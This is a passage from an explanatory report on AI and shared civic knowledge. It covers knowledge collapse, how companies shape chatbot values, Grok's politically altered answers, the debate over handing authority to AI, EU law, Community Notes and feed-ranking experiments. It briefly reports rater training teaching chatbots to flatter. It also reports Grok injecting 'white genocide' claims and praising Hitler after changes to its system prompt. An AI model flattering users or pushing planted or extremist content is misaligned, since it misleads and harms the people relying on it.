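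Researchers have tested some of these assumptions better than others. Liu and colleagues' experiments support the claim that AI replaces effort, at least for people who ask for answers, but Contractor and Reyes's results count against it for people who ask for explanations. Some evidence also suggests that people share less knowledge. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues add that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These declines don't directly measure lost knowledge, since people may have already answered some of the missing questions many times.

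The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is false in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the results. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension of the model, in which shared knowledge can still fall to a low level but not to zero. Their original assumption is more plausible for questions such as what a town's residents owe their pensioners, because no computer can check the answers.

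Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, as *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points out, so we don't know whether any real community is at risk of collapse. This makes it hard to justify the policy that follows from the model, which the MIT Stone Center summarises as a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. The policy would mean deliberately giving people worse advice, perhaps including medical advice, to prevent a collapse that may never come. A more attractive remedy in the model is to pool what people learn more effectively, which increases shared knowledge and makes collapse less likely. But pooling everything in one place may not be the best way. In a companion model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, presented in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes learning worse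 in at least one respect.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that people in the knowledge-collapse model are all alike and that generations never overlap, so older people can't pass on what they know. In most towns, a few people would read the council's budget whatever the AI advised and explain it to anyone who sat next to them at a meeting.

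## Who decides which values AI systems carry

A neighbour who has read the budget can keep some knowledge in circulation, but many residents will ask a chatbot first. How it describes the library depends on the choices of the company behind it, and sometimes on changes that a business or a government wanted. Some people fear that these choices will leave a community sharing a conception of the common good that someone else wrote.

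### From training text to hidden instructions

An LLM first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, so the company begins shaping the model's values when it chooses that text. If the company collects many council budgets and few parish newsletters, the model will learn more about libraries as an expense than as a warm place to sit in January, even if nobody intends this.

In the next stage, the company pays raters to compare answers, a process that also teaches chatbots to flatter. The company trains a second model to predict the raters' choices, then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. The raters follow the company's guidelines, so their choices reflect its instructions as well as their own taste.

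Written principles can replace some of the raters. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic has used since 2023, the model uses a list of principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers. A model then picks the better of two answers, as a paid rater would. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses its current list, the "constitution", to rank responses and make artificial training examples. Anthropic says Claude itself uses the constitution to build many kinds of these examples.

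The quickest way to change a chatbot's behaviour is through system instructions, which are text that the company, or a business building on its model, puts ahead of the user's message. Users usually can't see this text. Changing it doesn't alter the model, so whoever writes it can change the chatbot's answers within minutes and change them back just as fast. A resident who asks about the library on Monday and again on Tuesday, and gets different answers, can't tell whether a new instruction, new training or chance caused the difference.

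### What the companies ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it wants its model to be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". By default, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and not volunteer political opinions. Anthropic also favours "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude", partly because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society, and Anthropic wants to avoid homogenising people's views.

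OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". OpenAI described the February 2025 version's aim on contested subjects as "avoiding steering users with an agenda, defaulting to objectivity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text philosophically similar to the old one. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in hard cases.

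OpenAI and Anthropic differ over how far a model should act on values of its own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Under the Spec, OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour, models should follow a chain of command that runs from OpenAI through developers to users. Anthropic hopes Claude will have good values and judgement, and tells it to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". OpenAI's approach leaves more of the judgement to its customers than Anthropic's does, since Anthropic relies more on whoever shaped Claude's values.

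Anthropic makes even-handedness a default that businesses can switch off, for example to give students one-sided arguments for debate practice, though they can't have Claude deceive users in ways that harm them. Anthropic also concedes that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral". Where neutrality isn't possible, it aims for value judgements that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". This somewhat resembles Rawls's overlapping consensus, but Anthropic decides what the stakeholders would be comfortable with.

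Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations in Anthropic's consumer app touched on politics, policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. So a slant in these defaults would affect people mostly through explanations, and much less through open recommendations.

Testing for such a slant is difficult. Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* describes a test OpenAI built in 2025 from about 500 questions, with five political wordings of each topic. The article objects that OpenAI never defines bias and instead measures behaviour such as voicing political opinions, echoing a user's emotional language or covering only one side. A chatbot could do well on all of these measures and still discuss the library only in terms of cost,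 giving both sides of that argument without mentioning the pensioners.

Governments also put pressure on AI companies. In July 2025 the Trump administration barred "woke" AI from federal contracts and demanded "ideological neutrality" from the systems it buys. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness as this campaign intensified.

Critics of Claude's constitution ask who is accountable for it. Anthropic compares Claude with a trusted professional, but the Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* points out that a professional can lose a licence and be held liable for a bad decision. The legal scholar Yuval Shany asks how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its help for a researcher examining the company critically, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest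 article*. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make the text hard to amend, but notes that Anthropic doesn't say who must approve amendments. Publication helps with some of this because outsiders can compare the text with what the model does. Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to it.

### Elon Musk and Grok

In 2025, outsiders got an unusually clear view of an owner changing a chatbot's politics at Elon Musk's company xAI. In May, its chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that somebody had changed the system instructions without authorisation to make Grok give a specific answer on a political topic. The company promised tighter checks and started publishing the instructions.

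In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Early in July, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days, Grok was posting praise of Hitler. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction about politically incorrect claims. It blamed a separate update, live for 16 hours, that had led Grok to mirror the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. It isn't clear how much the withdrawn instruction contributed.

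Other changes to Grok attracted less attention. On 10 July, Grok's answer to a question about the biggest threat to Western civilisation was polarisation fuelled by misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day's version answered low birth rates. *The New York Times* tested Grok on 41 political questions, using successive versions of its published instructions. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left.

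Musk did control Grok's values, but clumsily. Burn-Murdoch's later test found Grok to the right of its rivals, yet it still steered simulated users away from the extremes. The commercial penalty for the Hitler episode also looks small. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, but in the week after the episode the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This counts against Williams's expectation that embarrassment will keep AI companies honest.

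The newspaper could run its test only because xAI had published the instructions. If Musk had changed the model's training instead, users would have seen new answers but had no instructions to compare. A more patient owner could also have avoided the absurdities that drew reporters.

### Asking the public

Some companies have asked outsiders what values their models should have. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI model. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own but can't reply to one another. The exercise produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Anthropic kept statements that had support in both opinion groups that Polis identified. The resulting constitution overlapped by roughly half with the company's own principles, and put more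 weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own constitution. The two did equally well at language and maths, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, while the two had similar political leanings. Neither model became a product, but in 2024 Anthropic used a principle about disability rights from the project in training Claude 3, which it released as a product.

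Two of the statements that failed were about the common good. One said that AI should put the collective or common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other said that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Anthropic left both out because the groups disagreed about them. Keeping only what both groups like is a reasonable way to decide how a chatbot should talk to people, but it skips the question a community most needs to argue about, which is whether the common good should come before individual liberty.

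OpenAI's collective alignment project, which reported in August 2025, asked just over 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to questions involving values. Their rankings mostly fitted the Model Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI considered changes to the Spec and adopted several, largely to clarify the text. It reported these changes but not how much they affected ChatGPT's behaviour. It also rejected some proposals. For example, participants were more willing than OpenAI to let ChatGPT produce political material tailored to particular audiences, but the company refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. The refusal was probably wise, though it could be called undemocratic because the company had the final say.

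Paid raters also cast a kind of vote, and the way training counts their votes affects the outcome. Suppose 100 raters compare every pair of three answers about what the council should do with the library: keep it as it is, shorten its hours, or close it. Fifty-one raters prefer the answers in that order. The other 49 prefer shorter hours, then closure, then keeping it as it is.

| Answer | Comparisons it wins |
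|---|---|
| Keep the library as it is | 51 + 51 = 102 |
| Shorten its hours | 49 + 100 = 149 |
| Close it | 49 + 0 = 49 |

The standard method gives each answer a score, *r*, and assumes that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with this probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

When raters disagree and every pair comes up equally often, the answer that wins the most comparisons gets the highest score. Here the chatbot would learn to recommend shorter hours, although a majority would rather keep the library as it is. If the company never shows raters the answer about closure, keeping the library wins by 51 to 49. Whoever picks the options can therefore change which answer wins, even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

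On an aggregative theory, such a total might count as the common good if the right people did the rating. On the other theories it would not, because a rater who reports which answer she likes is like the resident who asks only how often she visits the library. Polis came closer because people voted on principles for everyone, but they still couldn't hear each other's reasons, which projects in AI-run discussion try to add. Who counts as "everyone" also matters. People in 19 countries may agree that a chatbot should be honest, but they don't jointly maintain a library, and their average view can't settle what the members of one town owe each other. A larger sample would not be enough to meet Leo XIV's demand that communities openly discuss the ethical frameworks of AI.

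### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Public input into a model's values would matter less if people later let the model decide how to apply those values. In November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued over whether people should do so. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. Supporters point to self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer.

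Mills quotes earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. In a 2024 essay he imagined a possible economy that would distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", though he added that the systems' judgments could derive from human values. He has also said that people will want "to stay in charge" in many cases, even where they make worse decisions than AI would.

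His rivals didn't name Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Altman's colleague Dean Ball argued at greater length in a Harvard lecture, which he adapted as the essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He thinks the industry has quietly accepted that machines will replace people as the force that drives society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that this is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good.

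Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". Society, he wrote, should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, where faster decisions don't justify giving up self-rule. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but has a mixed view of letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish.

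Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. Five days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman went beyond a slogan and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

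In their stated positions, the two sides nearly agree. Both reject government by AI, and both sell products that automate decisions, including OpenAI's Decisions API. But a task can also be an act of government. Setting a branch library's hours is a task, and it determines whether someone who works until six can ever use the library. Calculating debts from tax records was also a task, and Robodebt got hundreds of thousands of them wrong. An economy in which AI decides whom to reward is clearly a case of AI governing, so Amodei's 2024 scenario fits poorly with the distinction he drew in November, even though he offered the scenario only as a possibility.

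Castro also cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that finance, politics and science could grow so complicated that nobody understands what is happening. This could happen without any handover. The councillors would still vote and sign the decision, but they could no longer tell a resident why her library had closed.

### What European law limits

As of December 2026, the European Union has gone further than most governments in regulating AI systems. Its laws mostly cover how companies rank content, whether people know they are dealing with a machine, and whether a person can challenge a decision. They barely address which values a model should have.

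| Law | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations | February 2024; 2023 for the largest platforms |
| DSA, platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users | They must offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to civic discourse and elections | 2023 |
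| AI Act, manipulation | Nobody may use AI to distort people's behaviour through manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | February 2025 |
| AI Act, labelling | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI; publishers must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest | August 2026; December 2026 for machine-readable marks from systems already on sale |
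| AI Act, human oversight | People must be able to understand, supervise and override high-risk systems | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | People have a right not to face a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, with some exceptions | May 2018 |

The ban on manipulation probably wouldn't cover the biased autocomplete that shifted people's opinions by half a point, because the ban requires significant harm and a slightly altered view of the death penalty is hard to present as significant harm. The labelling rule exempts AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A council could therefore publish, without a label, a chatbot's case for closing the library, as long as an official had checked it and the council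 took responsibility for it.

The postponement matters more, because the AI Act's duty to keep a competent person in charge of high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027. These systems include those that assess claims for public benefits, the area in which Robodebt operated, and those intended to influence how people vote. Even after that date, the duty will cover systems that influence voters only if they are intended to, so an ordinary chatbot that shifts opinions as a side effect would seem to fall outside it.

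The GDPR fills part of the gap by giving people the right to human intervention and the right to contest many automated decisions. But these rights cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can try to avoid them by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough.

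Regulators have acted on lesser problems sooner than on the central one, which is how platforms rank content. The European Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. In January 2026 the Commission widened an investigation of X to cover the risks of X's recommendation system, including the switch to one built on Grok. The switch matters because one owner would then control both the feed and the chatbot that people ask about it.

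National courts have sometimes been more direct. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to let Facebook and Instagram users keep a feed that is not based on profiling, because the apps kept switching them back to the profiled one. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had closed, finding that the company's human review was little more than symbolic. The AI Act has a shorter record, and the Commission could not fine makers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

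A right to an unprofiled feed may also change less than expected, since Gauthier and colleagues found that people keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to.

### Who checks the fact-checkers

Laws that make platforms responsible for risks to public debate give them a reason to use AI against false claims. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a paper in the philosophy of science, argues that a central system for this could harm the people who test claims now. It calls them knowledge intermediaries, meaning those who carry information from experts to citizens. In the town, they might include the librarian, a doctor and the reporter who covers the council.

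The argument starts from a circular problem. Engineers can't know that a flagged post is really misinformation unless they know that the flagging process is reliable, and they can't know that the process is reliable unless they know that the posts it flags are really misinformation. They can test a small sample by hand, but this gives them little evidence about the rest.

Software can't identify misinformation just by looking for false statements, because true ones can also mislead. European figures show about one reported death after vaccination for every 100,000 doses of Covid vaccine. The vaccine didn't necessarily cause those deaths, so someone who cites the figure as evidence of a "killer vaccine" misleads people with an accurate number. The paper argues that AI mostly detects the general features of misinformation, so it will miss careful distortions and remove some sound posts that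 look suspicious.

According to the paper, engineers can't break the circle by deferring to expert consensus, because somebody still has to choose which consensus to use. Experts sometimes agree for practical reasons while keeping their doubts, and majorities can leave out good dissenters. Few political arguments depend on findings so secure that nobody expects them to change, such as that the Sun is a star.

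The paper instead proposes treating AI as one intermediary among many, which others can contradict. A central checker might silence the people most likely to notice its mistakes, leaving the public with fewer ways to discover them.

The problem is less circular than this suggests. Later events expose some errors, and Hackenburg and colleagues found good agreement between their automated fact-checker and professionals. Williams points out that human networks also spread quackery. But the argument is strong for local claims, where no expert consensus exists. The librarian may know that the council's visitor figures leave out the school groups that come on Thursday mornings. A system trained to trust official statistics could well flag her correction as false.

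## Whether feeds can be redesigned to favour common ground

Bridging systems roughly work by favouring content or statements that people on opposing sides both approve of. An engagement-based feed promotes posts that draw replies of any kind, while a bridging feed would move a post up only if residents who usually disagree both liked it. The librarian's correction might do better under such a system, which would look at who found it useful instead of checking it against official figures.

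Showing people more posts from the other side is different from bridging and riskier, since they might mostly see their opponents at their angriest. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that simply breaking up echo chambers can increase polarisation. Bridging leaves out posts that only one side likes.

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a 2026 experiment by Jason Burton and others that compared the approaches. After 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts, another 1,000 people stated their beliefs before and after reading three of the posts. Those who read posts that their own political side had approved ended up more polarised and less accurate than people whose posts were ranked in any other way. Posts that both sides had approved brought liberals and conservatives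 closer together in some cases. But people found the posts approved by their own side more insightful, so a company that switched to bridging might disappoint its users.

### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) started in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes about posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. The public sees a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. To work this out, the software predicts every rating with one equation:

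predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The software adjusts the numbers on the right until its predictions match the real ratings as closely as possible. It gives similar viewpoints to people who rate notes alike, without data on their politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that these viewpoints align closely with political ideology.

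Suppose a post claims that the council has sold the library to a developer, and volunteers write three notes about it. Note A reads "The mayor's enemies are lying again". Note B links to the land registry, which still lists the council as the owner. Note C is new, and only left-wing raters have seen it. To keep the sums simple, assume that the overall mean is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1.

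| Note | Left-wing raters | Right-wing raters | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 say helpful | 0 of 10 say helpful | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | 50 of 50 say helpful | 50 of 50 say helpful | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 50 of 50 say helpful | No ratings | −0.42 | 0.08 |

For note A, the prediction is 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for a left-wing rater and 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for a right-wing one. Viewpoint explains all the ratings, so the note gets no credit for helpfulness, even though 90% of raters liked it. Both sides gave note B the same ratings, which viewpoint can't explain, so all the credit goes to helpfulness.

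Note C could be either helpful or merely partisan. The software penalises a large helpfulness score five times as heavily as a large viewpoint, so it attributes most of the praise to viewpoint. (The real system also pulls all these numbers slightly towards zero.)

In the 2022 version, a note needed a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 to appear, so only note B would have qualified. Note A would have qualified under an earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful".

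The equation measures agreement rather than accuracy, so a false note would also score well if both sides believed it.

### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The notes that appear seem mostly accurate, at least on subjects with good sources. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) cite a study of notes on Covid vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate. There is less reason to expect notes about a council's motives to be as accurate.

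Notes also change some minds. In a survey by Wojcik's team at Twitter, people who saw a note chosen by the algorithm were about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, although nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. Some people seemed to reject a tweet's specific claim but still call the tweet accurate, perhaps because they felt it expressed a larger truth. Similarly, a resident might accept that nobody has sold the library but still believe that the council has betrayed the town.

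The evidence on how much notes limit the spread of false posts is less consistent. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that notes reduced views, reposts, likes and replies, most of all when they appeared soon after the post. But *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites a team that first reported a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

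Delay may explain part of the conflict. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) found that a post's first helpful note took a median of 15.3 hours to be rated helpful, by which time many people have moved on from the post. Of about 1.8 million notes, only 11.5% had been rated helpful or unhelpful. The rest had too few ratings or too little agreement between people with different viewpoints.

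Community Notes on X are less likely to appear publicly when they concern politics, where a divided public most needs them, than when they concern entertainment. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which examined notes from September 2025 to March 2026, found that 5.7% of political notes written by people appeared publicly, compared with 11.2% of their notes on celebrities and entertainment. X also has a filter that holds back a note when its early support comes mainly from one side, even if most raters liked it.

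Community Notes also relies heavily on a small group of raters. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found that about 20% of raters gave 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters were more politically polarised than the rest. When they reran X's published algorithm without some of these raters, different notes appeared. Whether a note appeared often depended on a few dozen people. Bridging doesn't prevent this, because a few committed raters on one side can block a note by withholding the agreement it needs.

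### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began letting AI systems write notes, while still allowing only people to rate them. A year later the number of helpful notes shown each day had risen by 86%, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI. Their own system, the Community Writer, which uses versions of Grok, wrote 52% of all the notes that appeared in June 2026. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had no note from a person, and 30% had none from an AI.

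Raters tend to like these notes. Li and Bakker built a separate AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 written by people on the same posts. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing raters all preferred the AI's notes on average, though the advantage shrank towards both extremes. A smaller share of the AI's notes appeared publicly (13% against 18%), probably because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and got fewer ratings. When the researchers counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

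A note's popularity with raters is weak evidence that it is true, especially if the Community Writer wrote it, because SpaceXAI trains that system partly on what raters have liked before. It is somewhat reassuring that when Li and Bakker's raters disliked a note, they called it incorrect about as often whether an AI or a person had written it. They called AI notes unnecessary more often than human ones, typically because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

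Critics worry about who supplies the notes. In 2026 the news site Indicator complained that power over Community Notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", and the most productive writer is now affiliated with X itself. Human raters are a check on the company because they can reject any note, but they can only choose among the notes that have been submitted. If AI notes discourage people from writing, the public could lose corrections that only somebody like the librarian could make. This doesn't seem to have happened so far, as R Street found that the number of notes people wrote stayed roughly stable during the first seven months.

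### Moving hostile posts up and down

Community Notes adds information beneath a post. Changing the order of the feed affects far more of what people see, and until recently only the platforms could test such changes.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) got around this with a browser extension that rearranged X's feed before users saw it. *Science* published the study in 2025. Earlier attempts to show people more content from the other party had reduced polarisation in one experiment and increased it in another, so the researchers chose posts by hostility instead. An LLM scored each political post on eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of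 what participants saw.

The study took place in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. After three days with their normal feeds, some participants had hostile posts moved down for a week and others had extra ones added. The researchers compared each group with people whose feeds stayed the same:

| Change to the feed | Warmth towards the other party (0 to 100 degrees) | 95% confidence interval |
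|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.1 degrees | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts | −2.5 degrees | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The intervals almost reach zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. But the two experiments gave opposite results, as expected if hostile posts make people colder towards the other side. Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger and sadness while people were using the feed, though the researchers found no such effect in the survey afterwards. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience.

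This helps explain why the experiments at Meta and the comparison of X's two feeds found no change in affective polarisation. Those studies switched whole ranking systems or removed broad kinds of posts, while Piccardi's team picked out the posts most likely to cause hostility. Their experiment found no measurable effect on how often people used X or liked and reposted things, but it was too small to rule out modest changes.

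### Five algorithms on three platforms

A one-week test of demoting hostile posts doesn't show what promoting common ground would do over a longer period. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five algorithms for six months around the 2024 US election. Three came from a competition for researchers, and the organisers chose the other two. The 9,386 participants used a browser extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, except in the control group.

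| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | Not significant |
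| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones an LLM expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 SD |
| All five together | | −0.027 SD |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, but the experiment couldn't establish that any algorithm was better than another. Only Diverse Approval was designed to predict approval from both sides, as Community Notes does, and it had no significant effect on its own. The two algorithms with "bridging" in their names favoured posts with a certain tone, regardless of who liked them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for changing feeds than for bridging in particular.

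People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, which narrowed the gap between the two by about 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree scale. Trust in people in general also rose, by 1.7 points out of 100, which may matter more to a town than how its residents feel about parties.

The researchers found no effect on empathy for the other side, support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. The result for knowledge is surprising, because Add News filled up to 15% of people's feeds with news. If that much extra news didn't measurably increase what people knew, a feed is probably a poor way to give a community the facts it needs for debate.

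Platforms will also want to know whether people keep using them. Active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X, but fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. Nobody knows why the platforms differed. People also reported slightly worse experiences (−0.038 SD), mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that reading more about the other side may be "a downer".

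### Would a whole platform see larger effects?

A reduction of 0.027 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 49th percentile for polarisation. If a resident rates her own party at 75 degrees and the other at 25, a 1.5-degree change narrows the gap from 50 to 48.5, which she would hardly notice. The result also has some statistical weaknesses. The researchers tested about ten main outcomes, which makes a positive finding by chance more likely, and only 3,739 people completed the final survey. Piccardi's similar result makes chance a less likely explanation.

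Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with the long-term rise in American polarisation, about 0.6 degrees a year, and conclude that the algorithms reversed around two and a half years of it. The comparison helps show the size of the effect, but the algorithms didn't undo whatever caused the rise.

They give better reasons to expect a larger effect if a whole platform adopted such an algorithm. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People who become less polarised also share polarising material less often, so their friends would see less of it. And politicians, journalists and other frequent posters would have a reason to write differently if hostile posts stopped winning them an audience.

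The last reason seems the strongest, because the effect it describes would also reach residents who never open the app. But it is still a prediction, and posters could learn to imitate whatever the new algorithm rewards. An activist might make the same accusation about the council in compassionate language. Nobody will know which effect is larger until a platform tries the new algorithm.

One-off methods of reducing polarisation, such as a conversation or a quiz, have a larger average effect of 5.4 degrees, but it fades. An algorithm can run indefinitely and reach every user at once, so even a small effect could be worthwhile if it lasts. Members of the team are now building feeds that Bluesky users can choose. These may not help the general public much, since the people who choose a friendlier feed may be those who need it least. European law requires the largest platforms to reduce risks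 to civic discourse, but it doesn't require them to adopt any of these algorithms.

### AI summaries in discussions

A platform could also leave the posts in place and use AI to help people follow a discussion. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in which people joined simulated social media discussions, some with an AI-written summary. People who saw a summary engaged less with the discussion, but they wrote better comments, which were not systematically more toxic. Their comments also resembled the summary more closely.

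An AI summary can improve individual comments while narrowing what the group discusses. In the town with the library, a resident might open a thread with 80 comments and read a summary that mentions cost, literacy and internet access. She writes a sensible comment about cost rather than an angry one. But she may never scroll down to a pensioner's comment about spending January in the reading room, and the next summary will draw on one more comment about cost.

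*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that people's views on four public issues moved towards the position of an AI summary in their search results, and that a summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle. Whoever controls the summary in a discussion would presumably have similar influence.

AI can also take part in the discussion. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), 63% of people who posted in human-only discussions got no reply. That share fell to 27% with generic AI participants and 21% with AI participants that had personas. But people replied to each other less often when the AI was generic (0.35 replies per participant, against 0.48 in human-only discussions). When the AI had personas, they replied to each other about as often as in human-only discussions. A resident who gets a reply from an AI may feel heard,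 but she still doesn't know whether any of her neighbours read her post.

### Who decides what counts as prosocial

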